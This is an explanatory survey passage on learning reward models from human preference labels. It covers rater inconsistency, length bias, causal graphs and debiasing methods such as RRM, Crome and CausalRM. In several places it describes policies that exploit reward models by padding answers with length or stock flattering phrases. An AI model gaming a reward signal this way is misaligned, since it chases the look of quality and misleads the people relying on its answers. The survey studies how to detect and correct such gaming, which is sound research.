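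### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

More data would not solve the problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out what the person wants without further assumptions.

They explain a person's behaviour π using a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. The pair (p, R) is a possible explanation whenever p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that produces π for every reward function.

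A rater who chooses D over A could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

- The rater wants brakes that work and wrongly believes that oil helps.
- The rater wants exactly what they choose and never makes a mistake.
- The rater wants the opposite of what they choose and gets it wrong every time.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and chooses out of habit.

Treating the rater's actual choice as the true preference assumes that the rater never makes a mistake. This is one of the four descriptions, and the labels are the same under all of them.

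It is natural to reply that some of these descriptions are absurd and that a scientist should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity K of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Given any possible explanation (p, R), a short extra instruction produces the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a for some small number a. Given the behaviour, another short instruction produces the explanation by habit, so K(habit) ≤ K(π) + b. Putting these together,

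K(habit) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

The explanation by habit is thus almost as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases in detail, which Armstrong and Mindermann expect to make it more complex. If we reverse both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation, we get another explanation of similar complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

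The simplicity result is less secure than the first theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so they state the result only for "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition.

Reward modeling avoids the problem by assuming a planner, the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats raters as noisily rational: they make random errors, but they choose an answer more often the more they value it. Systematic bias breaks this assumption. If raters choose D over A 80% of the time because they misunderstand oil, the formula gives D a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, and more labels from the same raters only make that estimate more precise. This ambiguity is worse than the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, because confusing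 an error with a preference can reverse the order of the answers.

A developer could ask raters to explain their choices. That would help in practice, but explanations are also behavior, and a biased rater may give a mistaken one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers also need what they call a normative assumption, a claim about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational and so must share many such assumptions. Almost everyone would agree that a cyclist wants working brakes, but there is no similar agreement about how much reassurance a good answer should contain.

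### Preferences that people construct when asked

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a reward function, even if nobody can identify it. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) doubted that people always have complete preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues apply his work and earlier research on the same theme to preference data.

People often give different answers when the same question is asked in different ways. They may choose one option over another and then give the other a higher score. Describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate leads to different choices than describing it by its 10% mortality rate. The order of the options also affects their answers. Slovic explains this by proposing that people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than recalling one from memory. On this view, giving raters more time would change the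 conditions under which they construct a preference, not uncover one that haste had hidden, and someone still has to decide which conditions are best.

A constructed preference may still be informative. If a rater chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but they distinguish this from cases where the rater has no underlying preference and cases where the choice varies with something the model should not learn, such as wording or position on the screen. They also accept that many ratings probably reflect stable preferences, especially when the answers clearly differ in quality.

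### What happens when raters see the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the questions and interpret with caution |
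| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training |

To tell the types apart, they propose checking whether a rater gives similar ratings to the same item at different times, to the same content in different words, and to the same two answers in the opposite order. They would also check whether the rater takes a consistent position across items that involve the same value. But a rater who always understands "helpful" as "informative" will pass these tests, even if the developer meant something else.

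In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, the researchers found 136 cases in which one person gave nearly identical material scores at least 15 points apart. The answers were identical in only 65 of these cases, and different answers may deserve different scores. Of the 44 cases where the answers were identical and came from the same model, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive.

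These counts do not show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified the ratings themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar exchange as a non-attitude.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer certain prompts. Three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

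In the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis measures inconsistency differently, without repeated items. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that rater's scores. But two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in harm, so a rater who notices the difference may look inconsistent, while one who gives every privacy prompt the same score will look perfectly consistent.

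The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others pushes the verdicts towards "harmful". In simulated panels of five raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. The analysis does not show that the more consistent raters are right about harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out the less consistent ones would improve a reward model.

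Inconsistency may partly reflect how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 preference pairs, with the text blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Raters were more likely to skip the later parts of answers. This is a problem for the brake example because all four answers begin with the same 20 words. A rater who stops there can see that C and D are longer than A but not that one of them is dangerous.

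Raters who went back to an answer tended to agree more with one another. Those who spent longer reading tended to agree less, probably because hard comparisons take more time. Neither finding shows what would happen if the same raters were given more time, so a developer would need to run an experiment to find out.

### What people reward when they rate answers

The largest body of evidence comparing what raters say they want with what they reward also comes from PRISM. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people. Before using the models, each person stated how important it was for answers to have attributes such as being factual, safe or creative. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

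The researchers estimated how the score changes with 12 features of the text:

score = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error.

The conversation effect accounts for everything that the answers to one prompt share, such as a generous rater or a difficult question. The model and position effects adjust for some models scoring higher in general and for the order of answers on the screen. Each weight is therefore the difference in score associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature, comparing answers to the same prompt and holding the other measured features fixed.

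| Feature | Difference in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Fewer defects, such as cut-off text or repetition | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey had not asked about it. The effect was moderate, at 5.56 points, or about a tenth of the 52 points that scores typically spanned within a conversation. In later turns, when people compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length was smaller, at 1.84 points.

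People's stated priorities barely predicted these weights. The researchers had chosen seven of the features to match attributes in the survey, such as cautious phrases to match safety. If people reward what they say they value, those who rate an attribute as more important should give the matching feature more weight. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in stated importance was associated with a weight only 0.09 points higher (standard error 0.08), which is indistinguishable from zero.

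Most of the seven features were poor measures of what people perceive. The number of cautious phrases, for example, barely predicts whether a reader finds an answer safe. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on how strongly other participants thought each model displayed an attribute, and the corresponding figure rose to 0.85 points, with a standard error of 0.23. People who valued an attribute tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it, so it would be wrong to conclude that people don't know what they want. The apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on how researchers measure the attribute, although averaging over many people may also make the second measure more reliable.

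Specific requests predicted the weight people gave to length better than general priorities did. People could comment in their own words after each conversation, and the researchers used a set of rules to find requests about length in these comments. The rules identified at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of such requests. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, which came before the rating. However, the rules missed most requests, especially indirect ones.

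The link between the weight on length and what people ask for suggests that part of the weight reflects something people want and can describe. There would be little reason to expect this link if longer answers scored well only because they fooled people. More people asked for extra detail than for brevity. This matters when choosing a standard, because a developer who removed every reward for length would override the stated wish of those who asked for detail.

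People also differed in lasting ways. After converting the scores to a common scale, Chen and colleagues estimated an average length weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But a particular person's length preference can be stable and still be too hard to measure from ordinary ratings. With a median of six conversations per person, weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with weights from the other half (0.02 on average).

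Asking people why they chose an answer did not reveal much about length either. Their reasons closely matched how well they thought the answer did on the attribute they named, and were only weakly related to length or any other measured feature. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who sincerely says they chose an answer because it was informative may have got that impression from its length, or the answer may have been long because it contained more information.

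The study cannot distinguish these two cases because it is observational. Nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping its advice the same, and the 12 features do not measure whether the advice is correct or complete. The 5.56 points could come mostly from useful additions like those in C, mostly from padding like that in B, or from a mix of the two. The data are also limited to crowdworkers and models from late 2023.

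## Causal models of how labels arise

Ratings like those in PRISM show that longer answers score higher, but not why. A causal graph represents one possible explanation as a diagram, so a developer can work out what the explanation implies for a reward model and what evidence would count against it.

### Arrows, confounders and mediators

A causal graph joins variables with arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even if every other variable in the graph stays the same. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect.

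Larger graphs are built from three patterns:

- In a chain, rain wets the rotor and the wet rotor squeals. The wet rotor is a mediator, the thing through which the rain has its effect. Once a cyclist knows that the rotor is wet, hearing that it rained does not improve a prediction about squealing.
- In a fork, rain wets the rotor and also muddies the tyres. Muddy tyres then go together with squealing brakes, but washing the tyres will not quiet the brakes. Rain is a confounder, a common cause of both.
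- In a collider, two causes share one effect. Bad brakes and flat tyres both bring bicycles to a repair shop. Even if the two faults are unrelated in general, a bicycle in the shop that has no flat tyre is more likely to have bad brakes.

Suppose an analyst compares only cases that match on the middle variable, such as rainy days or bicycles in the shop. This removes a misleading association in the fork, hides a real effect in the chain, and creates an association where there was none in the collider. Whether to hold a variable fixed therefore depends on the graph, and the same data often fit more than one graph.

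### Three graphs that fit the same labels

For preference data, the simplest graphs have three main variables: the advice an answer contains (its content), its length and the label.

Length may predict the label only because content affects both. For example, useful checks make a response longer, and raters reward the checks. In that case, the causal graph has arrows from content to length and from content to the label, but no arrow from length to the label.

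Length may instead mediate the effect of content on the label. In this graph, arrows run from content to length, from length to what the reader understands, and from understanding to the label. "Sand the pads" is enough for a mechanic, but a beginner may need another sentence to understand the same advice. Cutting that explanation does harm, but padding doesn't help because it gives the reader nothing more to understand.

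Finally, length may influence the rater directly, as when a rater assumes that a long answer is thorough. The causal graph then has an arrow from length to the label as well as one from content.

| Role of length | If someone pads a short answer | If someone cuts a long answer but keeps its advice | What the reward model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of content | It wins as often as before | It wins as often as before | Score the content and give length no weight of its own |
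| Path to the reader | It wins as often as before | It wins less often | Give credit for words that explain |
| Direct influence | It wins more often | It wins less often | Remove the credit that raters give for length |

All three graphs can produce the same totals. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of unequal length. In 60 of them the longer answer adds useful advice, and in 40 it adds only padding. If raters reward advice and are indifferent to padding, the longer answer might win 75% of the 60 pairs and half of the 40, for a total of 65 wins. If raters ignore the advice and choose the longer answer 65% of the time in both groups, it also wins 65. Counting wins separately in each group would reveal the direct influence, but forming the groups requires already being able to tell advice from padding. Even with separate counts, the choices of raters who reward advice fit both the sign graph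 and the path graph.

The choice of causal graph matters most once a policy starts to learn from the scores. If length is only a sign of content, a reward model that counts words predicts the existing labels fairly well, but the policy can then add words without adding content, so length stops being a reliable sign. If length itself helps readers follow an answer, a reward model that ignores length will push the policy towards answers that beginners cannot follow. In real preference data, length probably plays all three roles, in proportions that vary from prompt to prompt.

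### What comparisons can reveal about causes

Labels do reveal causes under some conditions, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adapt from medical and social statistics. They imagine that each rater has a choice for every possible pair of answers, although the data show only the choice for the pair that the rater saw. Three conditions are enough to infer the average of the unseen choices:

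- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the rater would make when shown that pair.
- No confounding: the prompts and answers that a rater sees are unrelated to what the rater would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

The third condition cannot realistically be met for whole texts, because almost no answer appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a rater's score depends on a limited set of features and require only that every combination of those features can occur. A reward model can then score a new answer based on raters' choices about earlier answers with the same features.

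Ordinary data collection often breaks the second condition because the person who rates the answers also wrote the prompt. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and like such answers because of their profession. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both the answers a rater sees and the rater's taste. A reward model trained on these labels may learn that everyone who asks a technical question wants a technical answer.

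The positivity condition is hard to meet for length because complete answers usually need elaboration. Few answers are both complete and concise, so the data contain few cases that separate completeness from length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such gaps with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model scores answers on several qualities. They generated labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following a weight of three quarters, and varied how strongly the two qualities correlated in the training pairs. They then tested the trained reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

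| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by almost 5 points even without any correlation in training, so correlation explains only part of the drop of about 8 points at 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 is close to the 0.63 that the researchers measured across all of UltraFeedback. Both qualities are genuine parts of the rule in this experiment, so a reward model can go wrong in this way even when no feature is spurious. The researchers attribute the drop to scarce data, because the underrepresented combinations do occur occasionally and a large enough dataset would contain plenty of them.

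A second experiment tested confounding by the rater's aim. Some simulated raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often each group saw the type of prompt that matched its aim. When the match was perfect, all three reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Every model did better when each group saw a mix of prompts. One design also trained the model to remove the rater's aim from its internal representation, and it helped most when the confounding was strong. However, the researchers gave every model each rater's aim, which real preference data rarely include.

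They mainly recommend varying features deliberately while collecting data. But most developers already have a dataset, so the best-known methods either add artificial pairs to it or restrict what the reward model can learn from it.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

The dataset itself is the simplest source of new pairs. *RRM* ("robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a graph with two possible routes to the label. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one answer meets the prompt's needs. The two answers alone determine an artifact, such as a difference in length or formatting. The contextual signal has an arrow to the label, and the question is whether the artifact does too.

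Ordinary training cannot always distinguish a predictive signal from a spurious artifact. Suppose every useful check takes exactly 15 words. A reward model that gives 1 point for each check then makes the same predictions as one that gives 1 point for every 15 words. More generally, let the probability of a label be σ(a × signal + b × artifact). If the signal and the artifact are always equal, only the sum a + b affects the predictions, so a = 1 and b = 0 fit exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 1.

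Their remedy has four steps:

1. For each prompt, borrow the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts picked at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own two answers with each of the four borrowed ones, and label the prompt's own answer as the winner. Even the rejected answer wins, on the assumption that it is at least an acceptable reply.
3. Pair the borrowed answers with one another and label these pairs as ties.
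4. Sample half of the new pairs and keep those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.

The second and third steps produce 8 wins and 6 ties for every original pair, and after filtering the dataset has 2.4 million pairs, up from about 700,000. A borrowed answer about baking bread can be as long and as neatly formatted as an answer about brakes, so length alone predicts fewer of the labels. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, and the lengths are more balanced in the enlarged dataset.

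A 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The Chat Hard category improved most, from 51.54% to 65.57%, while Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by artifacts.

They also trained a policy with each reward model and had a language model compare its answers with GPT-4's. With the new reward model, the win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49% after a statistical adjustment for length. Without the adjustment, it rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Most of the adjusted gain therefore comes from the credit the adjustment gives for brevity. The ties contributed little, since the adjusted win rate was still 51.73% without them.

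The result depends on treating every feature that does not depend on the prompt as an artifact. This definition is too broad because it includes factual accuracy. The claim that oil improves a brake pad's grip is false whatever the user asked, yet two answers borrowed from other prompts count as a tie even if one is true and the other false.

The new pairs also don't compare the padded answer B with the short answer A, so a reward model could give a length bonus only to on-topic answers and still fit both the old and new labels. Liu and colleagues state that training on the enlarged data removes the arrow from artifact to label, but this follows only if the reward model treats length the same way for on-topic and off-topic answers.

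In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues retrained the method on UltraFeedback alone and compared it with an ordinary reward model and with their own method, Crome. All three used the same 9-billion-parameter base model.

| RewardBench accuracy | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.22% | 97.90% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
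| RRM | 82.54% | 97.12% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 97.54% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |

RRM still helps on Chat Hard in this comparison, but its average gain is smaller. This time Reasoning improves and Safety gets worse, so the changes in those two categories seem to depend on the training data.

### Rewriting one thing at a time

Answers borrowed from other prompts differ from a prompt's own answers in almost every respect. To measure the effect of a single change, a developer needs two answers that differ in little else, and a language model can write the second one.

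Crome's graph divides the properties of an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. In this graph, true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that this dependence would stay the same if the raters or the source of answers changed, but that correlations with the spurious attributes might change.

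To create the training data, a language model first lists the causal attributes relevant to the task. It then rewrites existing answers, making a good answer worse on one attribute or a poor answer better on one. From answer C, for example, it might produce a version with wrong advice about centring the caliper. The better answer in each pair is labelled as preferred. To train the reward model to ignore spurious features, the researchers also place pairs of original and rewritten answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. They keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model predicts incorrectly or with low confidence.

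The loss for a tie is −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 point and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Crome does not need a list of spurious features, which is an advantage because nobody can foresee every surface feature that a policy might exploit. It also beat the RRM model on 21 of 23 alterations that changed the test items but not their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. However, when the researchers trained reward models that score one answer at a time, Crome scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard (65.83% versus 69.15%).

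Crome needs a correct list of causal attributes, but it still averaged 85.15% on RewardBench when a smaller language model supplied the list, so the method does not depend on one particular model's judgment. A mathematical result supports the approach, but it assumes perfect rewrites and spurious attributes that are not effects of the causal ones. Length violates the second assumption whenever adding a useful check makes an answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues recognize that length can follow from content, which is one reason they place the rewritten pairs under unrelated questions. Under a question about bread, answers A and C tie because neither helps. As with RRM, this discourages a general bonus for length but does not show how much the extra words in C help a cyclist.

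In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) use a causal graph in which the prompt affects both the content and the length of an answer, content and length may affect each other, and both shape the text that the reward model scores. To vary length separately from content, they make some pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths and others with different content at similar lengths.

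The starting data was 50,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly longer. A language model rewrote the answers. It either changed the amount of filler and repetition while keeping the meaning, or removed and altered details while keeping the length. A classifier then checked the rewrites.

To diagnose length bias, the researchers scored a pair of answers with an existing reward model, changed the length of either answer and scored the pair again. They counted the pair as biased if the model's ranking reversed in more than half of these comparisons. This happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.43%. The sample excluded every pair in which the shorter answer had won, so the figure does not describe preference data in general.

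For each biased pair, the reward model was trained on the reversed preference, with the two answers now matched in length. It was also trained to prefer the original answer to a version of the same length with worse content. A policy trained with the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.18% against a fixed competitor, up from 18.97% for the earlier policy. Its answers averaged 1,118 characters, down from 2,048.

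The reward model's own results are much weaker. On pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about the level of guessing. It had stopped favouring length but could not pick the better answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench moved from 48.6% to 50.6%, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Kim and colleagues describe this as reducing length bias without compromising general performance, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in chat accuracy to the level of guessing. The policy may have improved in large part because it was no longer rewarded for long answers.

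The method relies on three stated assumptions: an answer divides roughly into content and length, a rewrite can change one and keep the other, and any preference between answers of equal length reflects content. The method can go wrong when an answer needs its length to convey its content clearly. Suppose the reward model prefers C to A, and a language model shortens C from 50 words to 20. The short version must drop a check or become very hard to follow. If the reward model now prefers A, the procedure records a case of length bias and trains the model to prefer A, although C was the better answer. The classifier should reject rewrites that lose meaning, but it rejected only about 1% of all rewrites.

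### Restricting what the score can depend on

Other methods leave the pairs unchanged and modify the training objective. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by Wang and colleagues, applies counterfactual invariance to reward models. Without perfect rewrites, the method cannot enforce this condition directly, so it uses one of the condition's consequences. In the paper's causal graph, a reward model that would give the same score at any length must also produce scores that are statistically independent of length.

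They sort the answers into groups by length and add a penalty whenever the scores in two groups have different distributions:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the differences between all pairs of length groups).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between the two groups as the largest gap between their averages for any function in a large family. With a suitable family, it equals zero only when the two groups have the same distribution.

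The unconditional form of the penalty compares all long answers with all short ones. The conditional form compares long chosen answers with short chosen answers, and does the same for the rejected ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 long answers, of which raters chose 60, and 100 short answers, of which they chose 40. A reward model that scores every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer −1 averages 0.2 on long answers and −0.2 on short ones. The unconditional form penalizes this difference, but the conditional form does not.

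In one experiment, the researchers created a preference for flattery by putting the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained policies and measured the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. This share was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

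This experiment suits the conditional form unusually well. The researchers added the phrase according to the label, so the causal arrow runs from label to phrase, and the phrase is independent of content among the chosen answers. If raters respond to length, the arrow runs from length to label. The label is then a collider, because content also affects it, and looking only at chosen answers creates a false association between content and length.

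For example, suppose that half of all answers are useful, half are long, and the two features are unrelated. A rater compares each answer with the same rival and chooses it 90% of the time if it is useful and long, 60% if it is only one of these, and 30% if it is neither. Among the chosen answers, 60% of the long ones are useful (0.9 / 1.5), compared with 67% of the short ones (0.6 / 0.9), because usefulness doubles a short answer's chance of being chosen but raises a long answer's by only half. A score that measured usefulness perfectly would therefore be higher on average for the short answers in the chosen group. The conditional penalty would penalise that difference, but the unconditional penalty would not, because usefulness and length are unrelated across all answers.

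Results on film and restaurant reviews confirm that neither the conditional nor the unconditional form is always better. Wang and colleagues built sentiment datasets in which every positive review was linked to one topic, such as food or music. On restaurant reviews that did not mention the topic, the conditional form raised average accuracy from about 69% to 98%. On film reviews it lowered accuracy from about 74% to 61%, while the unconditional form raised it to 88%. They leave the explanation to future work.

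For length, they report that policies trained with either penalty had better win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length deduction. As the penalty grew stronger, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. They interpret this as reduced bias, but the trend doesn't show at what strength the correction becomes excessive. They also acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. A reward model can overrate some long answers and underrate others, and still show no overall association between length and reward.

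Each of these penalties needs a named feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without one. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Their method, CausalRM, splits this representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and their graph has arrows from both parts to the predicted reward. Training is meant to remove the arrow from the non-causal part, in four ways:

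- The component that computes the score receives only the causal part.
- A limit on information discourages the causal part from carrying more than the score needs.
- A second component tries to predict the labels from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make that prediction fail.
- A third component rebuilds the original representation from both parts, so that the model cannot simply throw information away.

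CausalRM predicted preferences slightly better than the alternatives. Its accuracy was 85.6% on new mathematics datasets and 62.3% on new dialogue datasets, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for ordinary training. When the researchers grouped chosen mathematics answers by length, CausalRM's average score varied very little between groups (standard deviation 0.03). The other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores, so in this setting the correction worked against a bias towards brevity. However, the groups contain answers to different problems, and preference labels fix scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so similar averages don't show how the model would score a long and a short solution to the same problem.

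A deeper problem is that the rest of the model is trained to defeat the component that tries to predict the labels, which pushes anything that predicts the label out of the non-causal part. If raters reward padding, length predicts the label, so this training pushes length towards the causal part, where it can affect the score. In effect, "non-causal" means "not useful for predicting labels". That definition fits the sign graph if the model can read the content well, but it doesn't fit the graph in which length acts on the rater.

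Even so, CausalRM was fairly robust to an artificial cue that did predict the labels. Yang and colleagues put a stock opening phrase before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. On a test set where the phrase no longer reliably predicted the labels, accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data with ordinary training, and 1.7 points lower with CausalRM. The drop was 4.0 points for a competing model that limits information without splitting the representation, which suggests that the limit on information accounts for much of the protection.

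### The analyst draws the arrows

A critic can object that these methods assume the answer they are supposed to find. Wang and colleagues let the user choose the spurious factor, and they note in a footnote that the "true" causes their model learns are those the user believes to be true. Crome replaces the user with a language model, which may also be mistaken. For the brake question, the rewritten pairs will teach the reward model to value C's checks only if the language model lists completeness as a causal attribute.

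The objection is most serious for methods that require the reward to be independent of length. In the earlier points system, A and B are worth 2 points and C is worth 4. Suppose a dataset has three long answers like C for every one like B, and all its short answers are like A. A perfect reward model would give long answers an average of (4 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 3.5 points and short ones 2. The unconditional penalty treats this 1.5-point difference as an error. At full strength it would remove the whole difference, and the policy would earn much less reward for including the checks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the best level of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing, so any single rule will be wrong for some kinds of request.

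One reply is that ordinary training already makes an assumption. It credits every feature that helps predict the label, which is right only if raters never reward anything they shouldn't. Drawing a causal graph makes such assumptions explicit, so other people can examine and dispute them.

A causal graph makes predictions that can be checked, unlike a length penalty applied without a stated reason. A clear preference for B over A would refute the graph in which length is only a sign of content. Crome's graph implies that two answers with the same causal attributes are equally good whatever their length. If careful judges consistently preferred one of them, the list of attributes would be incomplete. These checks are difficult because they need a standard of quality and rewrites that change only one thing.

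Raters can supply some of the missing evidence by explaining their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that learns from people's choices which boxes to pick up. Every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one, so the labels cannot show whether size or colour matters. A short explanation, such as "because it picks up the large box", shows that size does. Hwang and colleagues train the reward model to base the preference on the features that match the stated reason. In tests where the old correlations no longer held, its accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of models trained by other methods.

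A rater who writes "because it tells me how to check the pads" would likewise identify what C adds to A. But reasons about answers are less reliable than reasons about boxes. As the PRISM study suggested, a rater may find B informative only because it is long. The graph then needs another arrow from length to the stated reason, and collecting more reasons of the same kind will not show how strong that effect is.

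## How to test whether a feature adds quality or only the look of it

Collecting more labels, whether or not raters give reasons, may not show whether extra words improve an answer or only impress raters. Two groups of raters can produce the same labels even though a longer answer is better for one group and worse for the other.

### Two worlds with the same labels

In the earlier example, B, the padded brake answer, beats A 60% of the time, and C, the answer with useful checks, beats A 75% of the time. That gives B a lead of 0.41 points over A and C a lead of 1.10. At least two different situations could produce these figures.

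In the first scenario, raters value detail and read each answer to the end. Many are beginners who like the reassurance in B and like the checks in C even more. The leads of 0.41 and 1.10 measure how much better the longer answers are for these raters.

In the second world, length misleads raters because they skim. A 50-word answer gains 0.70 points by looking thorough. If they read carefully, they would rate B 0.29 points below A, because B takes longer to read and adds no advice. They would rate C 0.40 points above A.

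| | B's lead over A | C's lead over A | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in the first world | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Quality in the second world | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Bonus for looking thorough in the second world | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Lead in the labels, in both worlds | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

A million more labels would only make the bottom row more precise, but the difference between the two worlds matters for the policy. With β = 0.5, B's 0.41-point lead more than doubles the odds that the policy writes B instead of A. That is right in the first world, but in the second those odds should fall by almost half.

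Telling whether a feature adds quality or only the look of it takes other evidence. Lamparth and colleagues mention interventions, such as rewriting an answer, and gold labels (labels from a trusted standard). More trustworthy labels can come from more careful raters or from real outcomes.

### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest way to measure how much a reward model cares about length is to subtract the average score of short answers from the average score of long ones. This mixes the effect of length with the effect of everything that tends to accompany it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, aim instead for the average treatment effect:

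effect = E[score of the answer with the attribute − score of the same answer without it].

A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so a language model has to write the other. The model also makes changes nobody asked for. For example, GPT-4o, the rewriter in this study, nearly always corrects typos. If the original has typos and the rewrite does not, the difference in score reflects the corrected typos as well as the intended change.

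Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice:

1. Take an answer that has the attribute, and ask the rewriter to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Ask the rewriter to put the attribute back into the new version.
3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second, and ignore the original.

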